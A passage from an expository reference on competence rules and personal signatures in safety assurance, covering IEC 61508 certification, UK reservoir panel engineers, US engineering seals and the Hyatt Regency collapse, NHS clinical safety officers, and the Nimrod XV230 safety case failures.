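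The guidance does not contain the criteria themselves. Many companies take them from a companion document that the IET first published in 1999. It has twelve units, including hazard analysis, software and independent safety assessment, and three grades: supervised practitioner, practitioner and expert. Experts are expected to know how earlier systems and safety management systems have failed. Generowicz describes how his firm, an Australian engineering consultancy, has used the criteria since 2004. Engineers claim the elements they think they have mastered, and an assessor checks those claims against documents the engineers have produced at work. The manager matches people to tasks before a project starts. Staff who need supervision may not sign a document as approved.

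A system like this takes a lot of effort. The 61508 Association says that many people found the IET's very detailed 2015 code of practice "daunting", and that the IET followed it with a simpler framework in 2022.

Customers often want something quicker to check. The *Functional safety handbook* from ABB, a Swiss-Swedish engineering company, criticises one-line contract demands such as "must have certified engineers", and says the people who write them often can't explain what they mean. In the handbook's case study, a supplier of control systems sent its safety engineers to get personal certificates and built a competence system on the IET and BCS criteria. The motives were partly commercial, since ABB lists limiting liability and winning more business among the benefits.

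The certificates come from several bodies and vary in difficulty. Generowicz reported in 2013 that candidates for the Functional Safety Engineer certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, needed an engineering degree or equivalent and three years' experience in functional safety. They then typically took a three-day course, with an exam on the fourth day. Candidates for the company's "Expert" grade needed ten years' experience and had to write a complete course of their own instead of taking an exam.

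The usual objection is that a certificate shows knowledge of the standard, not good judgement. Generowicz holds the Expert certificate himself, but when asked which certificate best measures competence, he answers "none of them". An exam can test whether an engineer can calculate a failure probability, but it can't realistically test whether she would notice that the failure data came from a cleaner and cooler plant than hers, or whether she can get a complete set of requirements out of a reluctant customer. The International Society of Automation, one of the certifying bodies, says that its own certificates recognise education only.

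Defenders of certificates can reply that nobody should rely on a certificate alone. HSE treats a certificate as evidence that reduces the work of an in-house assessment but does not replace it. The company should ask how long after the training the exam took place, whether it tested real experience, and how closely its setting matched the job. Generowicz likewise proposes adding evidence from the workplace.

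That answer is right but incomplete, because the person assessing workplace evidence usually works for the company that needs the engineer on the project next week. An outside examiner has no stake in the schedule. A certificate is therefore a decent way to catch people who don't know the basics, including those whose employers would prefer not to find out. To assess judgement, a company has little choice but to look at past work, preferably with an assessor from outside the project.

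### The third edition, and the standard's legal status

The second edition will probably be replaced soon. Voting on Part 1 of the third edition closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The new text includes more detailed competence requirements. The earlier voting draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), does not list these among its main changes, so the committee may have added them after national bodies commented.

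The draft also sets minimum levels of independence for more kinds of checking, and notes that a company can use a safety case to show that it conforms. The draft covers some software that uses artificial intelligence. IEC sorts AI software into three classes. It applies the standard directly to the first, adds requirements from a separate document for the second, and does not extend the standard to the third.

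IEC 61508 is not itself law. IEC publishes its standards as recommendations and does not certify that anyone complies with them. According to Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), a consultancy's introduction, the standard is not harmonised under any EU directive, so following it does not give a company the presumption of compliance that harmonised standards provide. In Britain, the legal duty comes from general legislation such as the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, and the standard matters as evidence of good practice. HSE says companies that follow its competence guidance will normally be doing enough to comply with the law it enforces, but they are free to take other action. A customer can also make the standard binding by writing it into a contract.

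The standard does not require any particular individual to certify that the system is safe. Under clause 6.2.1, the company chooses one or more people to take overall responsibility. They need no licence, and IEC cannot stop them from doing the same job elsewhere if the valve fails.

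## When must a named professional certify that something is safe?

People who work to IEC 61508 or write nuclear safety cases do not need a licence. In a few other fields, the company has less freedom to choose who signs. The owner of a new reservoir in England may not fill it until an engineer from a government list has certified how high the water may rise.

### Protected titles and reserved tasks

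British engineering has several protected titles, which only qualified people may use, but few reserved tasks, which only qualified people may do or certify. Anyone may call herself an engineer and design a pump or a factory robot, but only people on the register of the Engineering Council, which oversees the profession, may call themselves Chartered Engineers. The Council's Royal Charter protects the title, according to the Engineering Council's *FAQs*, and the Council takes people who misuse it to court. Andrew Ramsay, then the Council's chief executive, called the titles "effectively trademarks" in The Engineer's *Protected species*.

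To become chartered, an engineer applies through a professional institution, such as the one for civil or mechanical engineers. She submits evidence of her education and work, and experienced engineers question her about it. The benchmark is roughly a master's degree plus responsible experience, but the Engineering Council's *Standards Matter* stresses that she must meet the standard by whatever route she takes. She also promises to follow a code of conduct.

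If someone complains that she broke the code, her institution can investigate and impose penalties ranging from a reprimand to expulsion. If it expels her, she also loses the title, because registration depends on membership, but she can keep designing the same pumps if her employer still wants her.

The exceptions are a handful of dangerous jobs, including dam engineering, aircraft maintenance, railway signalling and gas fitting. The Engineering Council opposes a general restriction on who may practise because it thinks one could stifle innovation and look anti-competitive. It would support more specialist registers where justified. Its opposition to a general restriction is somewhat more credible because its registrants would gain from one.

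### Reservoirs

The *Reservoirs Act 1975* requires a "qualified civil engineer" to design any large raised reservoir and supervise its construction. In England, "large" means it can hold more than 25,000 cubic metres of water above ground level, or about ten Olympic swimming pools. England had 2,146 of these reservoirs in March 2025, and their failure could endanger around 2.6 million people, according to the British government's *Reservoir safety reform programme* (2025).

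An engineer has to belong to a panel to be "qualified" here; chartered status alone is not enough. Under section 4 of the Act, the minister appoints panel members for five years at a time, after consulting the Institution of Civil Engineers about whether each applicant is "qualified and fit". The minister can remove an engineer who is no longer fit. The Institution's list of required attributes, *All Reservoirs, Non Impounding and Service Reservoirs Panel Engineers*, includes detailed knowledge of how dams behave when they first fill.

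England and Wales have had four joint panels of reservoir engineers since January 2022, under the Welsh Government's *Joint Determination by the Secretary of State and the Welsh Ministers 2021* (2021). Members of the first may work on any reservoir. The second covers only reservoirs filled by pumping, and the third covers only those pumped reservoirs that have brick or concrete structures. Members of the fourth may supervise a working reservoir but may not certify a new one.

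Suppose a farm company builds an irrigation reservoir behind an earth bank six metres high. When the panel engineer thinks the bank is ready for water, she issues a preliminary certificate that sets a maximum water level and any conditions. For example, it might allow water up to three metres, with the level rising by no more than 30 centimetres a week. If she finds water seeping out at the foot of the bank, she can replace the certificate with one that sets a lower level. The company may not exceed that level, even if it needs more water.

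She must wait at least three years after the first preliminary certificate before issuing a final one. In it, she certifies that the reservoir is "sound and satisfactory and may safely be used for the storage of water", up to a stated level. If she has not issued it after five years, she must explain why to the owner in writing. The delay, which many safety cases lack, is sensible because she can watch the bank hold water through several winters before she certifies the reservoir.

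The regulator can designate a reservoir as high-risk if it thinks an uncontrolled release of water could endanger life. A panel engineer must then inspect the reservoir at least every ten years, according to Natural Resources Wales' *Know when to appoint an engineer*. The owner must carry out the engineer's safety recommendations, but can dispute them before a referee, who is also a panel engineer.

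A manager inside the company approves a nuclear site's safety case. A reservoir's owner chooses and pays the engineer, but cannot overrule her certificate, add her to the panel or remove her from it. The owner remains responsible for the reservoir's safety.

Much therefore depends on a small group of reservoir engineers. The government worries that there are too few of them, and it wants regulators to do more to assess and challenge their reports. The partial collapse in 2019 of the spillway at Toddbrook reservoir, above the Derbyshire town of Whaley Bridge, helped prompt the reform. The government planned to consult the public in autumn 2025, but the Environment Agency now expects the consultation later in 2026. In a letter, a minister gave 2027 or 2028 as the date for the new legislation (UK government, 2025).

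### The American seal

American states reserve a much wider range of engineering work for licensed professional engineers. Each state licenses them, usually after a degree, several years' experience and two exams, and each engineer has a personal seal. The Missouri Revised Statutes' *Personal seal, how used, effect of* requires engineers to put their seal on all final technical submissions.

An engineer may generally seal only work that she did herself or that others did under her "responsible charge", which means her direct control and personal supervision. This is a closer connection than finance executives need to certify other people's work. The test is who made the engineering decisions. An engineer who sets the loads for a roof, meets the designer every week and sends back beams that look too light is in responsible charge. An engineer who only checks the finished drawings and stamps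 them for a fee is not, even if the drawings are perfect.

In 2003, Missouri's licensing board tried to discipline an engineer, Bruce Bird, essentially for sealing plans that an architect had prepared without his supervision. Bird had reviewed the plans, changed them and sealed every page. The dispute went to court, though nobody claimed that the final plans were substandard, according to Ott Law's *Bruce F. Bird, P.E. v. Missouri Board of Architects*.

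The rule is useful because a reviewer sees only the choices that reached the drawing. At the chemical plant from the start of this reference, someone checking the engineer's finished calculation would see a plausible number for the heat of vaporisation, but someone who had supervised the work might remember that the plant had switched to recycled solvent and question the number.

Most states also have an "industrial exemption". Missouri's covers full-time employees of a manufacturer whose engineering relates to making, selling or installing the company's own products. So an engineer who designs brakes for a car company needs no licence, but she would need one to sell the public designs for footbridges. Defenders argue that a manufacturer can test many copies of a product and has to answer for it in court, while the owner of a one-off building usually can't judge the design. The exemption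 causes more problems when exempt employees make decisions about a building.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. This account follows the Missouri Court of Appeals' decision in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988).

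The fourth-floor walkway hung above the second-floor one. In the original design, six steel rods ran down from the roof through both, and each walkway rested on its own connections to the rods. If each walkway put a load $P$ on each rod, every connection would carry $P$.

The steel fabricator, Havens Steel Company, had trouble making this and proposed two sets of rods. One set would hold the fourth-floor walkway, and the other would hang the second-floor walkway from the fourth-floor one. Each fourth-floor connection then had to carry both walkways:

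$$P + P = 2P$$

This was easy to miss because the upper rods carried $2P$ at the roof in both designs. Only the load on the fourth-floor connection doubled. That connection had no spare capacity to absorb the mistake, since even the original version did not meet the city's building code.

Daniel Duncan, the engineer in direct charge of the structural work, worked for G.C.E. International under its president, Jack Gillum, whose seal was on the structural drawings. Duncan later testified that he had expected Havens to design the connections. But his drawings indicated that the engineers had already done so, and Havens prepared its own detailed drawings on that basis. When a G.C.E. technician asked Duncan about the switch from one rod to two, he replied that it was "basically the same". One of the architects testified that Duncan had assured him the new design was sound. The court inferred that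 Duncan had not done the calculations needed to know whether it was.

The engineers had another chance to find the error when the atrium roof collapsed during construction because of poor workmanship. The owner then paid G.C.E. to check the design of the whole atrium, and Gillum promised to look at every connection in the hotel personally. The firm checked only the roof steel, but reported that the suspended walkways were satisfactory. The fourth-floor connections failed about a year after the hotel was finished.

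The state licensing board filed a complaint in 1984. After a commission heard 27 days of evidence, the board revoked both men's licences and the firm's certificate to practise. The appeal court upheld the revocations in 1988 and interpreted the meaning of the seal broadly.

- The seal made Gillum responsible for the whole engineering project, because he had not attached a statement limiting it to particular documents.
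- He could not delegate that responsibility, so he could lose his licence for Duncan's failures as well as his own. (His own included sealing a drawing without reviewing it or making sure that anyone else had.)
- It was no defence that engineers customarily left such connections to fabricators. The law exempted fabricators' employees from licensing, and the court could not believe that legislators meant licensed engineers to pass their responsibility to people the board could not discipline.
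- The board did not have to wait for a collapse. The engineers had breached their duty, at the latest, when the defective design went into the building with their approval.

The court accepted a definition of gross negligence as conduct that shows "conscious indifference to a professional duty". This is worse than a slip, so not every mistake is a reason to lose a licence. The court also held that discipline exists to protect the public, not to punish the engineer.

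After the collapse, Gillum's seal on the drawings established that he was answerable, even though he could point to Duncan and Duncan could point to Havens. The seal was much less useful beforehand, because it looked the same on a drawing nobody had checked as on one he had checked line by line. It may even have made things worse, if it encouraged Havens to believe that a licensed engineer had designed the connection.

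The Missouri Revised Statutes' *Personal seal, how used* still lets an engineer name the documents she is vouching for and disclaim the rest. That is fair to an engineer who designed only the foundations, but somebody then has to make sure that another engineer has taken responsibility for the walkways.

### The clinical safety officer

In England's National Health Service (NHS), a licensed professional approves software, but the licence is in healthcare. The standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems, such as patient records and tools that help doctors choose a treatment. It requires the manufacturer to manage clinical risks, write a safety case and appoint a clinical safety officer to approve the safety case. A companion standard, DCB0160, requires a hospital or other care provider using the system to appoint its own officer and assess the risks in its own setting.

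According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the officer must be a senior clinician, such as a doctor, nurse or pharmacist, with current professional registration. The manufacturer must share the safety case report with the organisation that deploys the product. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* notes that ISO 14971, the international risk standard for medical devices, doesn't require such an officer or require manufacturers to share the report.

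An officer who signs carelessly may risk more than her job, because the body that registers her can end her clinical career. Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 1* (2025) calls the resulting "sense of jeopardy" one of the standards' great strengths. Safehand, which trains these officers, bases this opinion on experience, not on a measurement of whether signatures improve the work. In *The Clinical Safety Officer*, Safehand also advises officers to check that their professional indemnity covers the role. It argues that a surgeon should be as confident writing a safety case as repairing a hernia. But registration shows only that the surgeon is clinically competent, so the manufacturer still has to find out whether he understands safety cases.

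NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that the law requires them to comply with the standard. But according to its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, health bodies must "have regard to" the current version, which is weaker than a duty to comply. Parliament has strengthened the underlying law, with a "must comply" duty from July 2025 and powers over IT suppliers from February 2026, but NHS England expects to use these powers for future revisions of the standards. For now, a supplier's main reason to comply is probably that it wants NHS customers.

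The standard applies to a health IT system whether or not it contains a language model. If a company sells family doctors a tool that listens to a consultation and uses a language model to draft the notes, it needs a clinical safety officer. The officer has to consider hazards such as a draft that leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy.

Suppose the company's tests find this omission in one draft out of 2,000, and doctors catch nine out of ten. Over 400,000 consultations a year, the drafts would contain 200 omissions, and 20 would stay in the records. A clinician is well placed to judge what those 20 could lead to, and whether the screen should show allergies in a separate box.

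She is in a weaker position on the two rates, because both can change. The supplier may replace the language model with a version that omits allergies more often. The doctors may read less carefully after six months in which almost every draft was right. If they catch only half the omissions, 100 a year will stay in the records, even though the software has not changed. The safety case needs a plan for measuring both rates after the launch, and someone has to reopen it when either rate changes.

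On a natural reading, DCB0129 puts the duty on the company that sells the note-taking tool. A developer that only supplies a general-purpose model does not make a health IT system, so it would not need a clinical safety officer. The seller's clinical safety officer therefore approves a safety case that depends on a model built by another company, whose staff may not answer her questions.

NHS England says the standards do not adequately address the risks of AI, including "ambient voice" tools like this one. The current version of DCB0129, 4.2, dates from 2018. In 2025 NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers. All the groups wanted to keep the requirements mandatory. They also asked for stricter rules for riskier products, better coverage of AI and clearer consequences for organisations that ignore the standards. A public consultation ran from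 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. NHS England will next publish a response with its proposed approach, so version 4.2 remains in force for now.

### Why licensing has barely reached software

The United States did try to license software engineers. In 2013, the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which runs the licence exams, first offered one in software engineering. Ten state licensing boards had written in support of an exam (C+S Engineer, *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*). Several engineering and computing societies and the Texas board then helped to develop it (NSPE, *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam*, 2018).

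NCEES counted only 81 candidates for the exam over five sittings, at a time when the country had more than a million software developers. Only 19 people registered for the April 2018 sitting. NCEES has to review any exam that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. Its review committee saw little prospect of growth, and NCEES withdrew the exam after April 2019.

Most developers had no reason to take the exam. Many worked for companies that sold their own software, so the industrial exemption could cover them. Few employers wanted the qualification, and customers rarely asked for sealed code. States also require licence candidates to have years of experience and to pass an earlier exam in engineering fundamentals.

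The numbers show little demand for a licence that gave its holder almost no exclusive work. The reservoir panels would probably also be short of applicants if owners could fill their reservoirs without a certificate. The numbers are weaker evidence of whether licensing would make software safer.

### Should software engineers need a licence?

The most direct argument for licensing is consistency. An American engineer needs a licence to design a public walkway, but a programmer may not need one to write the code that opens a floodgate. The public can't inspect either, and a mistake in the code could kill more people. A licence would guarantee some minimum knowledge. As at the chemical plant, a careless programmer who lost the licence could not do the same work elsewhere, and a careful one would find it easier to refuse to sign.

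Opponents doubt that examiners would know what to test. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main American computing society, opposed licensing software engineers in 1999 because it thought licensing was premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. Structural engineers can look up the strength of a standard connection, while software engineers have fewer established methods for predicting how often a new program will fail. This objection seems weaker for basic practices, such as testing what happens when a sensor breaks, and an exam could cover those.

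Responsible charge is harder to adapt to software. One engineer can supervise the few people who make the final drawings for a walkway, but a large program may have hundreds of authors, rely on open-source code from outside the project, and change several times a week. If an engineer sealed it on Monday, the program in use by Friday might be different. Some software is never final, and Missouri does not require engineers to seal preliminary or incomplete documents.

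Most software can't injure anyone, so requiring a licence for the whole occupation would keep capable people out of harmless work. It also wouldn't keep out every careless person, since Gillum and Duncan both had licences.

These objections are strong against licensing everyone who writes software, but much weaker against reserving a few dangerous tasks for qualified people. A law could let anyone write the floodgate program but forbid the operator to switch it on until a qualified person had certified it. The certificate could cover one version and lapse when the code changed, which would at least make the problem of weekly updates visible. DCB0129 already works somewhat like this, since it lets manufacturers hire any programmer but requires a registered clinician's approval of the safety case.

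The NHS could rely on an existing profession because medicine already had registers, exams and disciplinary bodies. Where the danger lies in the software itself, a government would have to set up a panel. The panel would need examiners who knew the subject, enough candidates to keep fees and waiting times reasonable, and a body willing to remove people who signed carelessly. The British government worries about finding enough people even for dams, which engineers have built for centuries.

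## Do competence rules and signatures prevent bad safety cases?

The safety case for the RAF's Nimrod patrol aircraft had the safeguards a cautious reader would look for. The manufacturer's engineers analysed the hazards, an outside company acted as independent adviser, and people at that company and at the Ministry of Defence signed the work off. On 2 September 2006, the year after they finished, fuel caught fire aboard Nimrod XV230 over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died.

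The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, to find out why, and he reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He investigated both the aircraft and the people behind its safety case, and criticised ten of those people by name. A single accident can't show how often competence rules and signatures fail, but inquiries rarely trace a bad safety case through so many of the people who handled it.

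### Fuel next to a hot pipe

The fire had been possible for decades. Around 1969 the manufacturer fitted a duct that carried very hot air from the engines through the lower fuselage, near the fuel system. The manufacturer's successor connected a cooling system to the duct around 1979 and added permanent in-flight refuelling equipment around 1989. According to the review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the most likely cause of the fire was fuel that overflowed during refuelling and touched the duct in a bay beside a fuel tank.

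The crew could do nothing about the fire because nobody could reach the bay in flight and no automatic extinguisher covered it, as Haddon-Cave (2017) told nuclear engineers in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. The first warning came eleven minutes after refuelling, and the last radio contact five minutes after that, according to *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, an account by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance.

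Three organisations worked on the safety case between 2001 and 2005, at a cost of about £400,000. BAE Systems, the manufacturer's successor, did the first two phases, in which its engineers listed and assessed the aircraft's hazards. The ministry's Nimrod Integrated Project Team, which managed support for the fleet, did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

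BAE's engineers noticed the hot duct and listed it as hazard H73. But when BAE handed over its work, 40% of the hazards were still "Open", with work left to do, and 30% were "Unclassified", with no risk category. Many of the open hazards had only a vague note that further work was necessary. H73 was both open and unclassified, so BAE had not reached a conclusion about it.

The project team then went through the outstanding hazards and rated H73 "Tolerable". Army Technology reported that the team's leader, Group Captain George Baber, later said they had graded an explosion in that bay as "improbable". He said a higher grade would have led to further action. Haddon-Cave described the safety case in his speech as "entirely outsourced" to the manufacturer, but the ministry's own staff gave H73 the wrong rating.

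"Improbable" was an expert judgement, and a poor one. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. It is worth working out how much 30 years of flying can prove. If a fleet has flown $n$ hours without a certain kind of accident, we can be about 95% confident that the accident rate $r$ per flying hour is no higher than

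$$r = \frac{3}{n}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fleet had flown 300,000 hours without this fire and flew another 10,000 each year. The rate could still be as high as one fire in 100,000 hours, or one lost aircraft every ten years. Most of those hours shouldn't be counted, because the refuelling equipment arrived only around 1989 and the RAF began to use the aircraft much more heavily in the late 1990s. If only the last 60,000 hours resembled current use, the same calculation gives a rate of up to one loss every two years.

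The team also had reason to suspect that the rate was not low. Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and people had come to see this as normal. In November 2004, before the safety case was complete, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call". But he noted in *XV230 Chapter 13*, republished by the RAF veterans' association UKMAMS OBA, that managers had not monitored trends in the leaks or analysed past duct failures. Even a good engineer would have struggled to grade H73 properly without those records, though she might have asked for them.

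### How the independent adviser came to endorse it

BAE presented its work to the project team and QinetiQ at meetings in 2004. Haddon-Cave found that BAE's representatives gave the misleading impression that it was complete, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open or unclassified. In his speech, Haddon-Cave said the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

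QinetiQ should have been the safeguard against this. According to the executive summary, QinetiQ sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical meeting, and its people asked no intelligent questions at the handover meetings. It later signed off BAE's work without reading any of the BAE reports, contrary to the relevant regulations and standards. It had also never clarified its role.

The customer's checks also failed. The project team did not read BAE's reports carefully, and it never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case. In ONR's terms, the team had not acted as an "intelligent customer", a phrase Haddon-Cave also used.

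QinetiQ was a separate company with its own management, so it formally resembled the "independent organisation" that IEC 61508 requires for the most dangerous systems. This independence stops a reviewer from protecting her own work or her boss's schedule, but it doesn't ensure that she reads the reports. The extra signature may even have done harm, because a manager who saw it could reasonably assume that somebody at QinetiQ had read them.

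The people at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, knew the aircraft best, but none of them had helped to write the safety case, and few knew that it existed. ONR repeats the detail that it could be fully accessed from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site. A mechanic at Kinloss might not have been competent to write a fault analysis, but he could have told the author how often he mopped up fuel.

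### Was Nimrod unusual?

Aerossurance quotes Haddon-Cave as finding similar problems in "a significant proportion" of the ministry's safety cases, though he gave no figure. In his speech, Haddon-Cave said that secretaries at consultancies had prepared some of them, and that authors had padded others to justify the invoice. An enforced competence rule would have prevented the secretaries from preparing safety cases.

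He also pointed out that most of these complaints were old. Lord Cullen had heard them at his public inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. The inquiry's report began to appear in 2001, the year work on the Nimrod safety case started. An assistant chief inspector of railways told Cullen that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". A former inspector said that auditors checked paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

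Tim Kelly, the York safety engineer, described several ways in which a poor argument can pass for a good one. ONR reprints one example, a diagram containing the claim that "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and a reference to the hazard log, which does not fully support the claim. Anyone who had followed such a reference at BAE's handover would have found H73 open and unclassified. Haddon-Cave had seen diagrams that were yards long, and Kelly also warned that complex, coloured diagrams can make both their makers and their readers overconfident.

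This testimony all comes from experienced people who had mostly looked at safety cases because something had gone wrong. It establishes that unread, padded and one-sided safety cases were a known problem in at least two industries, but not what share of safety cases are bad or whether that share is lower where authors have to pass an assessment.

ONR also lists, as a symptom of a weak case, expert judgement that supports a claim "without sufficient rigour and challenge". The grading of H73 is a good example. The remedy is for somebody to ask the expert what the judgement rests on. That question is easy to answer if there is a leak record, but awkward if the only support is that the aircraft have always been flown that way.

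### Ten named people

Haddon-Cave said he named people only where he thought it necessary, fair, proportionate and in the public interest. According to SKYbrary's *Nimrod Review*, his test was whether their conduct had fallen "well below" what could reasonably have been expected of someone with their rank, role and responsibilities at the time. The table draws on The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* and reports his conclusions as a reviewer, which are not court findings.

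| Person and role | What Haddon-Cave concluded |
|---|---|
| Chris Lowe, chief airworthiness engineer, BAE Systems | Bore the heaviest responsibility for poor planning, management and execution. Overestimated his own abilities and was prepared to obscure how incomplete the work was |
| Richard Oldfield, leader of the project at BAE Systems | Managed it badly and did not come clean about large gaps in the analysis |
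| Eric Prince, flight systems and avionics manager, BAE Systems | Was prepared to let the customer be misled about how complete the work was |
| Martyn Mahy, task manager, QinetiQ | Signed off BAE's reports, or approved their sign-off, without reading them |
| Colin Blagrove, technical assurance manager, QinetiQ | Failed to stop QinetiQ signing off work when it should not have |
| Group Captain George Baber, leader of the ministry's project team | Failed to make safety his first priority and did not take reasonable care in signing off the project |
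| Wing Commander Michael Eagles, head of air vehicle on the team | Delegated the project "wholesale" to someone too inexperienced to manage it |
| Frank Walsh, safety manager on the team | Assessed hazards in a "slapdash" way, and covered up when he realised he had overlooked things |
| General Sir Sam Cowan, first Chief of Defence Logistics | Gave too little thought to what a 20% cost-cutting target would do to safety |
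| Air Chief Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger, his successor | Did not question whether it was sensible to press on with the target at the same pace |

A competence rule would have helped most with Frank Walsh. Haddon-Cave thought the ministry should never have left him to manage the project with little or no supervision. A task-by-task assessment, as ONR expects at a nuclear site, would probably have shown that he needed a supervisor. It would also have exposed Eagles's decision to give him the job.

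Lowe is a harder case. A chief airworthiness engineer would usually look competent on paper. But the Nimrod review was the first of its kind for an old aircraft, and Haddon-Cave thought that Lowe had underestimated the task. IEC 61508 calls for closer attention to whether a person's experience fits the job when the work is novel. An assessor who followed this might have asked Lowe how many safety cases he had written for old aircraft, and might have found that neither he nor anyone else available had written one.

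Technical competence was mostly not the issue for the remaining people at BAE and QinetiQ. Mahy could presumably understand an engineering report, since reading them was part of his job. Oldfield and Prince knew enough about the gaps that Haddon-Cave criticised their failure to disclose them. An assessor would have had to test whether these people were willing to report unwelcome results, which is what assessments measure least reliably.

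The signatures did not prevent the accident either, but they later helped to establish who had accepted the work, much as Jack Gillum's seal did after the Hyatt Regency collapse.

### The response: a regulator and named commanders

The defence secretary, Bob Ainsworth, told the House of Commons on 17 December 2009 that the government would create a military aviation authority and change how the ministry managed airworthiness, according to UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009). The Military Aviation Authority began work in April 2010. Until then, the RAF and the ministry had largely regulated themselves, and their airworthiness staff worked in organisations under heavy pressure to save money.

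Haddon-Cave also recommended "clearly identified Duty Holders" in the front-line commands, according to Aerossurance's summary. A military duty holder is a named officer who answers personally for the risk to life from flying particular aircraft, whereas a civilian dutyholder is usually a company.

Which officer is chosen matters more than the officer's title. Baber's team bought support for the Nimrods but did not send crews to Afghanistan in them. A front-line commander decides whether crews fly, so she can stop the flights if the safety case worries her. She also talks to the crews and mechanics, who have reason to tell her about leaks. She is less likely to understand a fault analysis and will depend on engineers for that.

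The RAF was already putting personal authority in writing at least ten years before the loss of XV230. Air Chief Marshal Michael Alcock, its chief engineer in the early to mid 1990s, sent letters to directors who supported aircraft, and a critic of the review has published an example, *Airworthiness delegation*. In it, Alcock orders the recipient to act immediately on anything that casts doubt on an aircraft's airworthiness and to keep him informed of significant safety matters. These letters did not protect XV230 after the organisation around them had changed.

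Such letters are still part of the ministry's system for equipment projects. The Ministry of Defence's *SMP02. Safety Committee* says that the chair of a project's safety committee should be a competent person with a letter of delegation setting out the scope of their responsibility and authority. The committee may take safety decisions only if certain people are present, including the project safety manager, the design organisation, the customer and the author of the safety case report. All of them have to be suitably qualified and experienced. If this rule had applied to the 2004 handover meetings, an author would have had to attend and answer the customer's questions, but the customer would still have had to ask how many hazards were open.

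Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", so that authors would look for dangers instead of assuming safety. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC Issue 3* is still a manual for "Air System Safety Cases", though it has a chapter on the pitfalls of the Nimrod case. He also recommended that the regulator own each aircraft's Risk Case, and that the regulator and the armed services write the cases themselves. Taking the work away from consultants makes sense after Nimrod, but giving ownership to the regulator is more doubtful, because it would then have to criticise its own document.

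It is hard to say how much safer military flying became as a result. DE&S, the ministry's equipment and support organisation, says the review led to "far-reaching improvements", but it is judging its own department. The evidence from the RAF's E-3D Sentry radar aircraft is more mixed. In 2016 the RAF effectively grounded all six after a routine inspection found serious problems with wiring and cabin conditioning. Speakers at a 2017 seminar on ageing aircraft complained of poor wiring maintenance on the Sentry, and Aerossurance said this made it question progress since 2006. But the RAF did stop flying the Sentries before a fire killed a crew, which it had not done with the Nimrod.

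### Evidence from auditors' signatures

Catastrophic accidents are too rare to test signatures on safety cases by simply comparing accident rates before and after they were required. Company audits are better suited to such a test because thousands take place every year. An auditor also resembles an independent safety reviewer in some ways. He checks a document that someone else wrote, the company he is checking pays his firm, and other people rely on his conclusion.

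British auditors used to sign only in their firm's name. For financial years that began after early April 2008, the partner in charge of an audit has also had to sign in their own name. By law, this signature does not add to the partner's civil liability, so any effect the rule had presumably came through the partner's reputation and attention to the work.

Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared British companies before the rule with the same market in its first year. They used several indirect measures of audit quality:

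- Abnormal accruals fell. These are accounting adjustments that a company's business does not readily explain, and they can be a sign that managers are massaging the profits.
- Fewer companies met an earnings threshold, such as avoiding a reported loss. An unusual number of companies just above the line can also suggest massaging.
- Auditors issued more qualified reports, in which they state a reservation about the accounts.
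- Reported earnings became more informative to investors.
- Audit fees rose.

All of these changes were statistically significant. The higher fees could mean that partners spent more hours on each audit, or that they charged more for their personal exposure.

A before-and-after comparison can mistake a general trend for the effect of a rule, so Carcello and Li also compared the British companies with matched companies in the United States and other European countries. To see why, take some invented figures. Suppose that qualified reports rise from 3% to 6% of audits in Britain, and from 3% to 5% elsewhere, where no rule has changed. The effect of the rule is then at most

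$$(6 - 3) - (5 - 3) = 1$$

percentage point, not three. Their results were generally consistent with better audits after this comparison too.

The timing is still a problem, because the rule took effect in the middle of the financial crisis, when auditors everywhere had reasons to be stricter. Matching British companies with foreign ones removes the effect of the caution common to both, but not of anything peculiar to Britain, such as the shock of its own bank failures.

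A milder American rule, which took effect in 2017, requires the audit firm to name the partner in a public filing, but the partner does not have to sign the audit report in their own name. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared the companies affected with several control groups and found little evidence that the rule had improved audits.

The two results are compatible. Signing a conclusion yourself may make you more careful than having a colleague enter your name in a form. American partners already faced regular inspections and a serious threat of lawsuits, so publishing their names may have added little. The British improvement may also have been partly an effect of the crisis. We can't tell from these studies which explanation is right, and I would not base a safety regime on the British result alone.

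Personal signatures have not ended bad audits. In *Reward for failure*, Brackley, Jabbour and colleagues describe significant deficiencies in British audit practice that came to light when the builder Carillion, the travel company Thomas Cook and the retailer BHS collapsed, all years after the signature rule took effect. Partners' pay at the large accounting firms reached record levels in the same period.

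### How far this carries over to safety

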